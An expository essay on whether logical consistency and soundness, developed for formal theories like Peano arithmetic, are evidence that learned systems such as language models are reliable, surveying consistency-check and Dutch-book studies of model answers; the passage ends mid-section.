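# Consistency and soundness as evidence that a learned system is reliable

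## Formal theories, learned systems and what it means to compare them

Logicians devised the notions of consistency and soundness to grade formal theories, whose axioms are written down. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. Other properties lie between these two in strength. People now also use these terms when discussing learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a language model that answers questions or a neural network that steers a vehicle. Nobody writes down the axioms of a learned system, and it is not obvious that it has any. Whether a formal property of such a system is good evidence that people can rely on it depends on what the property guarantees, how it carries over to a trained system, and what "rely" means.

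### Theories, proofs and numbers

An axiom is a statement that a theory starts from, and a rule of inference permits a step from earlier statements to a new one. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. Any proof can then be checked mechanically, however hard it was to find. A theory consists of its axioms and everything that follows from them, including consequences nobody has worked out. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* calls this being closed under logical consequence.

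The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which deals with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under addition and multiplication. Its core is a much weaker theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has a handful of axioms such as "x + 0 = x" and "0 is not the successor of any number". PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still recognise them. With induction, PA proves in a few lines that 0 + x = x for all x. Q cannot prove this, although it proves each particular case, such as 0 + 5 = 5.

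A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The intended model of PA is the standard natural numbers, which are those reachable from 0 in finitely many steps, and an arithmetical statement is called true when it holds of them. PA also has models that contain all the standard numbers plus extra elements larger than every one of them, and no list of axioms in the language of PA can exclude these models. A consistent theory can therefore prove a false statement. For example, it may prove that some number has a property that no standard number has, and remain consistent because one of the extra elements could have that property.

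### Three claims about a program

Suppose a developer uses a learned assistant that reads programs and makes claims about them. Arithmetic can express such claims, because a program, its input and the record of its run are all finite strings, which logicians encode as numbers.

"This program halts on this input" means that there is a number k such that the program stops within k steps. We can check any given k by running the program for k steps. A claim that some number or input has a checkable property is called a Σ1 statement, and an object that makes it true is called a witness. Here the witness is the number of steps.

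A Π1 statement is a claim that a checkable property holds for every number or input. "This program never writes outside its buffer" (the block of memory reserved for it) is a Π1 statement because it means that for every input and every k, the program has written nothing outside the buffer by step k. Testing can refute such a claim with one bad run but cannot prove it. A proof can be as hard as that of a deep mathematical theorem. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and write outside its buffer only if it finds some. The claim that this program is safe is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, which went unproved for about three and a half centuries.

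"This program answers every request" has a more complicated form: for every request there is a k such that the program has answered within k steps. This is a Π2 statement, "for all" followed by "there is". Katoen (2018), in *Hardness of Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, classifies the textbook halting problems in the same way, with halting on a given input in Σ1 and halting on every input in Π2. A finite test can neither confirm nor refute the Π2 claim in general, and a request that has waited an hour may still get its answer in the next minute. Adding a deadline, as in "This program answers every request within 10,000 steps", makes the claim Π1, because each instance can be checked and a single late answer refutes it.

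Even a theory as weak as Q proves every true Σ1 statement, a result called Σ1-completeness. For any particular numbers n and m, Q proves the correct values of n + m and n × m, and it proves that different numbers are different. It also proves that the numbers up to n are exactly 0, 1, …, n, which turns a claim about "every number up to n" into a finite list of cases. Q can therefore settle any statement whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds. If a statement "some x has property θ" is true, and θ can be checked in this way, then some particular n has the property, Q proves that n has it, and the existence claim follows. So if a program halts at step 4,812, Q has a proof of this that is in effect a transcript of the run. Buffer overruns are also finite events, so Q refutes every false claim of buffer safety.

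True Π1 statements are not guaranteed to have proofs. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms a machine can recognise leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this statement is purely universal. Σ1-completeness ensures a proof for every true claim that a program halts, but a theory with this property can still prove that a program halts when it does not.

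The grades differ in which errors they exclude. Simple consistency, the weakest, excludes only outright contradictions. A theory is 1-consistent, or Σ1-sound, if every Σ1 statement it proves is true, so it never proves that a program halts when the program in fact runs forever. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each individual number, that the number lacks it. Soundness, the strongest, requires every theorem to be true.

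### Carrying the notions over

None of this applies directly to a language model. Researchers connect formal theories to language models in three ways, and a result obtained in one way is weak evidence about a system studied in another.

The most direct way to compare a learned system with a formal theory is to collect all the statements the system would affirm under a stated way of asking, called its assertion set, and treat them as a theory. The program assistant is then inconsistent if it affirms both that a program never overruns its buffer and that the same program overruns it on input 7. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. It represents a model's output as a set of propositions and compares this with the set a human would reach from the same situation. The model counts as fully sound if its propositions all lie within the human set in every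 situation. Soundness in this sense means agreement with people, which differs from truth wherever people are wrong.

A second approach leaves the learned system outside the logic. The system proposes a proof, and a fixed program, the checker, accepts or rejects it. The system can be erratic without weakening the formal guarantees, because these depend on the checker and the theory whose proofs it checks, so both must be reliable. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry problems, pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that carries out the deductions. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that this engine lacks a formal proof of soundness, meaning a proof that whatever it derives is true in every model of the axioms, and that its results therefore often need expert review.

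Finally, people can prove theorems about the learned system. A theorem can concern one network, for example that a controller's steering command stays below some limit for every sensor reading in a given range, or a whole class of systems. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines an AI system that may abstain but must be correct whenever it answers, and proves that being accurate and trusted is in tension with matching human reasoning. The definition does not require the system to prove anything itself or to be useful, so a system that abstains on every question satisfies it.

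### Where an assertion set differs from a theory

The comparison between an assertion set and a theory is the most natural of these, but it fits worst because a theory has definite members, while whether a language model's output affirms a statement can depend on how someone phrases the question.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, took 350 short reasoning questions and reformulated each in four ways, such as by double negation or by contraposition (turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P"). Most reformulations kept the correct answer, and some reversed it in a known way. In runs from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of the questions. It was right on both the original and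 the passive-voice version 98.7% of the time, but on both the original and the contrapositive only 72.4% of the time. The inconsistency therefore comes mostly from logical operations and much less from surface wording. It is not inevitable, since o4-mini, a model trained for reasoning, answered all five versions correctly for 96.9% of the questions.

These percentages do not count contradictions in the logician's sense. When Gu and Chen set the reasoning effort of the larger GPT-5.4 to high, its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% of families to 20%. The model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. An assistant that gives the right verdict in one wording and withholds it in another lacks closure, because it fails to affirm something that follows from the premises. It has not contradicted itself, which would require affirming both a statement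 and its negation.

Sometimes a model's answers seem inconsistent because of how the questions are worded. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on the same inferences, using several forms of question. Average scores on the affirmative forms were within about four points of one another, while those on the negated forms ranged from 29.2% to 58.4%. The worst form was "does it not follow", on which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each dropped by 60 points or more. But in ordinary English, "does it not follow that…?" often invites a yes, just as "does it follow that…?" would. A model that reads it that way may have misunderstood the tester without holding contradictory views about the inference. Anyone pooling answers from different wordings first has to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

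A learned system can still give different answers when the wording stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and repeated each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls random choice among possible next words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still varied between identical runs; possible causes include rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changing server load. For a task with success rate p, the team scores repeatability as (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. The team calls this quantity consistency, but it measures answer stability, which a system can have while repeating the same falsehood.

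Closure raises a separate difficulty, because a theory is closed by definition while a speaker has to accept the consequences of what they say. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) starts from the idea that whoever asserts a proposition becomes accountable for what others can infer from it. A learned assistant can fail to meet that obligation. It might affirm that a loop runs at most 64 times, writes one byte per pass, and writes consecutively from the start of a 64-byte buffer, and then deny that the loop stays inside the buffer. The same paper warns that context matters too. An answer given within Euclidean geometry does not contradict the opposite answer given within hyperbolic geometry.

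Adding all the consequences of the assertion set would not repair it if it contained even one contradictory pair, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An assistant that contradicted itself once would end up with the same theory as one that did so a million times. It makes more sense to examine the raw answers, under a stated prompt, context and number of samples, and to report how often they conflict. This gives a rate, whereas consistency in logic is a yes-or-no property.

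### Reliability

Engineers have no single definition of reliability, as *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) observes, but many of their definitions share a form. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask whether an AI system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. On their account a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools that the claim covers) and evidence. For a comparison with the formal grades, a plain version will do: reliability is how often a system is right, or does what is needed, on the tasks and under the conditions in which people use it. If D is the distribution of inputs that users actually send, then

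R(D) = the probability that the system handles x correctly, when x is drawn from D.

Unlike reliability, consistency and soundness do not depend on the input distribution D. Suppose that the program assistant judges 99% of short programs correctly and 60% of long ones. Its reliability is 95.1% for a team whose programs are 90% short, and 63.9% for a team with the opposite mix. But if its assertion set contains a contradiction about one program, the set is inconsistent for both teams, even if neither will ever write that program. Soundness does not depend on the mix either. A sound assistant never affirms a falsehood about any program, but it may give no verdict on most of them.

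How much abstention counts against a system depends on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or hands the case to a person. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, which is stricter than most users would be. Whether a success rate is acceptable also depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent succeeding on 90% of tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but still be unfit to run unattended.

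## Simple consistency and what it guarantees

A theory is simply consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Such a theory can still prove false statements, but if it contains enough arithmetic, every Π1 statement it proves is true. Π1 statements are a large class that includes claims that a program never overflows a buffer.

### Explosion and models

In classical logic, a theory that proves one contradiction proves every statement in its language, a result logicians call explosion. Suppose a theory proves both A and "not A". From A, it can derive "A or B" for any statement B, and from "A or B" and "not A", it can derive B. For example, a theory that proves both "this program never writes outside its buffer" and its negation also proves both "every program is safe" and "no program is safe". A theory is therefore consistent exactly when there is some statement it does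 not prove. For theories containing Q, which proves that 0 and 1 are different, logicians usually take "0 = 1" as the test case, so a consistency proof shows that the theory cannot derive "0 = 1". Explosion does not necessarily cause harm in practice, because people and learned systems draw only a few of the conclusions open to them.

Consistency also guarantees that a theory has a model, though not always the intended one. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 establishes this for first-order logic, where "for all" ranges over objects such as numbers and not over sets of them. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) sets out the standard way to construct an unintended model of PA. The construction adds to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a proof of a contradiction would use the new ones only up to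 some c > n. The ordinary numbers satisfy all of those if c stands for n + 1, so no such proof exists. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent and has a model, in which c stands for an extra element beyond the standard numbers.

In such a model, a program that really runs forever may "halt" after c steps, so consistency alone is no reason to believe a claim that a program halts.

### Why consistency secures Π1 theorems

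Consistency guarantees more for safety claims, because of a short theorem. If T is a consistent theory that proves every true Σ1 statement, then every Π1 statement that T proves is true.

For the proof, suppose that T proves "every x has property P", where P is checkable, but some number n lacks P. A finite computation establishes that n lacks P, so "some x lacks P" is a true Σ1 statement, and T proves it. T then proves two contradictory statements, which is impossible if T is consistent.

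Suppose T proves that a program never writes outside its buffer, but the program does write outside it on input 17 at step 203. If T contains Q, T also proves that this write occurs, so T is inconsistent even if nobody ever knows that the second proof exists.

The University of Birmingham's *Hilbert's Programme* gives this argument and its converse. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including false Π1 statements such as "every x differs from itself". A theory that contains Q is therefore consistent exactly when all its Π1 theorems are true.

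The proof does not depend on how T derives its theorem. The axioms of T may concern very large infinite sets, and some of them may be false. If someone adds to PA the false axiom that a certain endless program halts, and the resulting theory is consistent, its theorems about buffer safety are still all true. A user can therefore rely on such a conclusion without believing the premises.

This guarantee extends to any claim that a developer can put in Π1 form. If a consistent theory containing Q proves "this program answers every request within 10,000 steps", the claim is true. But if the theory proves only that the program answers every request eventually, the claim may be false, because no finite computation refutes a false claim that a program halts. The theory may prove that the program is still running at step 1, at step 2 and at every later step, and never prove the general statement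 that would contradict the halting claim. Ruling out such errors requires a stronger property, 1-consistency.

### Hilbert's programme

The link between consistency and truth was central to the German mathematician David Hilbert's plan for the foundations of mathematics. Paradoxes had appeared in set theory and in Gottlob Frege's foundation of arithmetic, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer rejected arguments that treat an infinite totality as given. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert’s Consistency Program*, quotes Hilbert asking, "where else would reliability and truth be found if even mathematical thinking fails?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, he proposed in 1921 to formalise all of mathematics and then to prove, by methods that nobody disputed, that the formal system contains no derivation of a contradiction.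 These methods, which he called finitary, deal with concrete signs, such as the strokes 1, 11 and 111, and with operations on them that a person can carry out.

Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's who had sided with Brouwer, objected that this would "secure not truth, but the consistency of analysis". Frege had made a similar criticism earlier. It is a fair objection to consistency in general, and Hilbert's answer from the later 1920s amounts to the theorem above. He separated real statements, which a calculation can verify directly, from ideal statements, which involve the infinite. He compared ideal statements to the imaginary numbers, which are useful for obtaining results about ordinary numbers whatever one thinks of the imaginary numbers themselves. A consistency proof would show that every real statement proved by ideal methods is true.

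Hilbert saw that a consistency proof also supports general claims such as "1 + n = n + 1 for any n". Suppose someone has derived such a claim by ideal methods. If calculating the two sides for some particular n gave different results, the calculation and the derivation together would make a contradiction, which the consistency proof has ruled out. So the two sides are equal for every n. If the consistency proof is finitary, this whole argument is too, and the justification for the claim doesn't rely on the infinite.

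The University of Birmingham page describes Hilbert's plan as a sequence of theories, each of which proves the consistency of the next. Consistency is itself a Π1 statement ("no string is a proof of 0 = 1"), so if the first theory is consistent, what it proves about the second is true, and so on up the sequence. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out this plan, because a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency, let alone that of a stronger one. It is still true that if a theory is consistent, the Π1 statements it proves are true, but Hilbert had no undisputed way to establish the consistency.

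Philosophers still disagree about what Hilbert's program required. The logician Craig Smoryński held that Gödel's first theorem was enough to defeat it. On his reading, Hilbert wanted ideal mathematics to prove no real statement that real mathematics could not prove by itself, and Gödel's unprovable sentence is an exception if general claims count as real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Detlefsen replied that it is enough if ideal mathematics never conflicts with real mathematics. Consistency guarantees Detlefsen's condition but not Smoryński's. Detlefsen's standard is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to run a computer program, because the safety theorem has to be true and it hardly matters whether a weaker theory could also have proved it.

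### A consistent assistant that is wrong

Besides consistency, the proof uses two other conditions, and the program assistant satisfies neither. Suppose the assistant affirms "this program is safe on all inputs" but never evaluates input 17, which crashes the program. The claim is false, but no two of the assistant's statements conflict, so its assertion set is consistent.

One missing condition is closure under logical consequence. "Safe on all inputs" implies "safe on input 17", but the assistant might answer "cannot tell" when asked about input 17. The other is Σ1-completeness. The crash is provable in Q, but the assistant will report it only if it runs the program or predicts the run correctly. Adding closure alone does not expose the error. If the assistant infers from its general claim that input 17 is safe, its answers are consistent but both are false. A contradiction appears only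 when something makes the assistant affirm the crash, and whoever has established the crash already knows that the safety claim is false.

Consistency is therefore a much weaker requirement for an assertion set than for a theory. It covers only the answers that the system would give, whereas in a theory it covers every consequence of the axioms, including records of crashes that nobody will ever compute. An assistant that declares every program safe and denies every report of a crash is consistent, but if three in ten of a team's programs can crash, it is wrong about all of those.

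Suppose that all the assistant's statements are Π1 claims about safety. Adding them to the axioms of Q and considering everything that follows recovers the theorem's guarantee, but it saves no work. If one of the claims is false, Q refutes it and the combined theory is inconsistent. If they are all true, the standard numbers are a model of the combined theory, which is then consistent. The theory is therefore consistent exactly when every claim is true, so establishing its consistency is the same task as establishing the claims.

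An assistant that can execute code can get a partial version of this guarantee. If it runs the program on every input in some range, reports each result correctly, and accepts what its general claim implies for each input, consistency ensures that the claim holds throughout that range. This is exhaustive testing, which is practical for a program that reads one byte and so has 256 possible inputs. A program that reads eight bytes has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million runs per second would take more than 580,000 years.

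### Searching for a contradiction

The claim that a theory is consistent has the same logical form as the safety claims, and a search can likewise refute it but not confirm it. A program can go through all finite strings in order of length and check whether each is a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory. If the theory is inconsistent, the program eventually finds such a proof and stops. Otherwise it runs forever, and the search never settles the question, because the shortest proof of 0 = 1 could always be longer than any string checked so far.

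As Artemov notes, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves, for each particular number n, that n does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove the single formula that covers all n.

Confirming consistency requires an argument that covers all derivations. Hilbert's method was to describe an operation that transforms any derivation into a special form, then prove that the operation always works and that no derivation in that form ends in a contradiction. Such arguments can contain errors, so a consistency proof is only as good as evidence as its reasoning and the principles it uses. In 1928 Hilbert announced that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory, but shortly after Gödel published his theorems, von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

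### Bounded consistency

A finite search can confirm the weaker claim that the theory T has no proof of length n or less that ends in a contradiction. Logicians write this claim as Con_T(n) and measure a proof's length in symbols or bits.

Bounded consistency gives a bounded version of the theorem about Π1 statements. Suppose T proves a program safe in m symbols, but the program crashes on some input and T can prove the crash in r symbols. Together, the two proofs form a contradiction about m + r symbols long. If T has no contradiction of up to N symbols, r must be larger than roughly N − m. For example, if the safety proof is 10,000 symbols long and N is a million, a proof in T of any crash must be more than about 990,000 symbols long. This rules out quick crashes but not slow ones, which could be enough assurance for a program that someone restarts every night.

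Con_T(n) is hard to establish for a useful n. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary strings of up to 100 bits, so checking them one by one becomes infeasible long before n reaches a million. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T itself has much shorter proofs of Con_T(n), with lengths bounded by a polynomial in n (a fixed power such as n³, up to a constant factor). The logician Pudlák (2017) reviews the answer, most of which is his own work, in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*.

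Friedman showed that every T-proof of Con_T(n) has length at least n^ε for some fixed ε greater than 0. The argument, a finite version of Gödel's, uses a sentence that is true exactly if it has no T-proof of length n or less. If it had such a proof, it would be false, a finite computation would prove this in T, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the sentence is true and every T-proof of it is longer than n. This sentence has a short proof from Con_T(n), so a proof of Con_T(n) cannot be too short either. Con_T(n) takes only about log n symbols to write, so its proofs are far longer than the statement.

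In the other direction, Pudlák proved that polynomial length is enough for a wide class of theories, including PA and the standard set theory ZF. The obvious way to prove T consistent is by showing that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true. PA cannot do this in general, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements. But a proof of length n contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for those. Most of Pudlák's work goes into keeping these definitions and the arguments about them short.

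Some theories have finitely many axioms, can encode sequences of their own objects, and have a rule that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that one exists. For these theories, the length of the shortest proof that rules out contradictions of up to n symbols grows at least as fast as n/(log n)² and no faster than n, so the bounds nearly match. Ignoring constant factors, the shortest proof that rules out contradictions of up to a million symbols is between about 2,500 and a million symbols long.

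These proofs cannot reassure anyone who doubts T, since they are proofs in T, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Pudlák makes this point and regards a different case as the important one, in which a weaker theory S, which people already trust, proves Con_T(n) for a stronger T. When T is S plus the statement that S is consistent, S does have such proofs, but the known ones amount to a search through all the candidates. Pudlák (2020) explains in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* that their length is exponential in n.

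He conjectures that for every S there is some T such that the S-proofs of Con_T(n) outgrow every polynomial. In a stronger version, this holds for every T that proves the consistency of S. T needs to be stronger than S in some such way, because adding an unprovable truth to a theory does not always make the proofs long. For example, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of the theory PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened form of the claim that PA is consistent.

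A proof of the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. In outline, if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could recognise the true statements of bounded consistency, and we could adopt them all as axioms of S. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák linked the conjecture to the question of whether propositional logic has an optimal proof system, meaning one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) still lists that question among the main open questions of the field.

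*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains what Pudlák's conjecture would mean for someone who accepts only the reasoning in S and wants to know whether looking for a contradiction in PA is a waste of time. If the conjecture applies to S and PA, any proof in S that she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she could read it and still have reason to keep looking.

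## Testing a learned system for contradictions and incoherent probabilities

Anyone with access to a learned system can test it for contradictions by asking it related questions and comparing the answers, even though nobody can list the system's proofs. If two answers conflict, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without needing an answer key.

### The procedure

The tester first fixes how to elicit an assertion: the prompt, the permitted answers, the number of samples and the treatment of refusals. She then chooses a rule that all true answers obey and generates groups of questions it applies to. If users will ask each question in a separate session, she does the same. She then counts the groups whose answers break the rule.

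Five kinds of rule are common. For the program assistant, they might be:

- Negation: it should not answer yes both to "does this program halt on input 7?" and to "does this program run forever on input 7?"
- Rewording: it should give the same verdict when the question is "does this program ever stop, given input 7?"
- Implication: if it affirms that a program halts and returns 0, it should not deny that the program halts.
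- Transitivity: if it ranks program A as faster than B, and B as faster than C, it should not rank C as faster than A.
- Monotonicity: the number of inputs on which a program finishes within k steps cannot fall as k grows, so the assistant's estimates should not fall either.

If the assistant gives the answer that a program halts on input 7 and, in another session, that it runs forever on the same input, one of the answers is false. The tester knows this even if nobody can tell whether the program halts, but she does not know which answer is false. If two numerical answers should be equal but differ by d, at least one is off by d/2 or more.

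A contradiction shows that the system made an error only if the consistency rule is valid. If rewording a question slightly changes its meaning, for example, two different answers may both be right. Counting contradictions also misses every error that the system repeats consistently, so the count gives a lower limit on how often the system is wrong.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduced this form of the method to find mistakes in systems whose answers people cannot grade. Each rule is a pair of conditions, P and Q. If some inputs satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q, so a model whose answers to those inputs violate Q has made a mistake. Software engineers call the same idea metamorphic testing.

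They first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board without pawns or castling rights, rotations and reflections don't affect the game, so they should not change the rating. The team generated 200,000 such positions and compared the ratings of each under seven rotations and reflections. The largest difference between a position's ratings exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions, so at least one rating for each of those 180 was off by more than 0.25.

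Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. When the team used a genetic algorithm to look for positions with large differences, instead of choosing positions at random, the share of differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2% in three runs. The results are more favourable for Stockfish, another leading engine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication in which deeper search made Stockfish much more consistent, and in which every position had a depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

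Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models for forecasts, and called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
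| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row is not comparable with the first, because the team took the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 0.04 therefore counted as a strong violation, whereas the negation rule required 0.2. Randomness does not explain the results, because when the team asked the same question four times, the variation in the answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations found with rewordings.

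Improving one kind of consistency did not improve the others. When GPT-4 was instructed to write down the opposite question and answer both together, it strongly violated negation consistency in only 2.9% of cases, but its rate of strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

In the third test, the team took the records of 1,560 real suspects, made ten altered versions of each that were clearly better or worse, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Concluding that the model made a mistake relies on the legal norm that a worse record should never help a suspect, as well as on logic.

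### Violation rates in newer models

Tests on models from 2025 and 2026 still find violations, at rates that depend heavily on the rule and on the way of counting.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off. The models included GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family but none of the strongest systems of 2026. In the worst case, 47% of the groups of paraphrases received conflicting verdicts, although average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. To check that each paraphrase kept the question's meaning, the team required both a language model and a separate entailment program to accept it, and human annotators agreed with them on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. But the verdicts on factual questions were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so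 answering one wording and abstaining on another counts as a conflict, while giving two different wrong answers does not.

Models have more trouble with negation. The 2026 study *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* inserted negations into prompts that models had completed correctly, so that the old answers no longer fit. The models changed their answers in only 28.9–62.6% of cases. A model that repeats its answer might name Paris both as the capital of France and as a city that is not the capital of France.

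Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested transitivity by asking models which of two items came first, for every pair in a set of 20. They estimated the smallest share of answers that would have to change for all the answers to fit a single order. Across three sets, this share was 1.1–9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 3.7–14.7% for o4-mini and 21–63% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. These figures may be somewhat too high because the team used an approximation, as the exact minimum is computationally hard to find. Even so, o4-mini did much worse here than on Gu and Chen's reformulated reasoning questions.

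Even when few comparisons fail, many cases can contain a failure. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examines four language models that judge the quality of texts. Their overall rate of transitivity violations ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%, depending on the model and the criterion, yet between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one violation. This is expected when each document allows many comparisons. For example, if a document allows 50 independent comparisons of three items, and 1% of comparisons fail, about 39% of documents will contain a failure.

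Refusals can also distort the count. Hu and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pawnless chess positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. No model gave evaluations within three pawns' worth of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly rejected the rotated position as illegal. For one model, only 32 of the 500 pairs had two ordinary scores, so an average over those pairs would have hidden most of its failures.

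Some rules are also easier to satisfy by luck than others. Of the four possible pairs of yes-or-no answers, only one violates "A implies B", so random answers pass 75% of the time. They pass a negation test 50% of the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this by reporting the share of the possible improvement over chance that a model achieves. On their scale, a 90% pass rate scores (0.90 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.6 for implication and (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.8 for negation. After this correction, they found that larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones. They studied the next-word predictions of pre-trained models, which may differ from the answers of a finished assistant.

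### Betting against incoherent probabilities

Two probabilities can conflict even if no single outcome refutes either of them. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which is the counterpart of consistency. A standard way to test coherence is to treat each probability as the price of a bet.

Suppose a system gives P(A) = 0.6 and P(not A) = 0.5. If it bets according to these numbers, it should pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. A bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.10. If the two probabilities had summed to 0.9, the bettor could have bought both tickets from the system and made the same profit. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite collection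 of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

People's prices are not always coherent either. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a real market on rain in Dallas in January 2026 that priced "above 3 inches" higher than "above 2 inches". A trader who could sell the first ticket and buy the second at those prices would keep the difference and could not lose, since any month with more than 3 inches of rain also has more than 2. Google's Gemini 3 detected the discrepancy when it made its forecast.

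Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use betting profit as a common measure for ten rules. They imagine that the forecaster runs a market in which traders can move its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p earns log(p/a) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) dollars if it does not. The logarithms are natural, and either amount can be negative.

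Suppose the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its negation. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which sum to 1. If the event happens, the trader's total is log(p/a) + log(p/(1 − b)). If it does not, the total is log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − p)/b). The guaranteed profit is largest when p makes these totals equal, and it is then

V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

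When the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and makes about $0.01. The profit is smaller than in the ticket example because the prices move against the trader. The measure is also stricter near certainty. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.11 also add up to 1.1, but they allow a profit of almost $0.06.

Paleka and colleagues counted a group of forecasts as a failure if the guaranteed profit was at least $0.01, so the pair 0.6 and 0.5 is at the threshold. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation tests, 56% of the rewording tests and 27% of the implication tests. The team also tried to repair a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, by replacing its forecasts with the prices the trader would set. This made the model more consistent on the rule used for the repair, but not reliably on other rules.

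### Dutch books against the models of 2026

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the most profitable set of bets across all of a model's answers at once. They measure profit per dollar of total stake, so the two $1 tickets above give $0.10/$2 = 0.05. This number is also the smallest x such that moving each stated probability by at most x can make the whole set coherent. Here 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.5 becomes 0.45. At least one of the stated probabilities is therefore off by 0.05 or more, whatever the right ones are.

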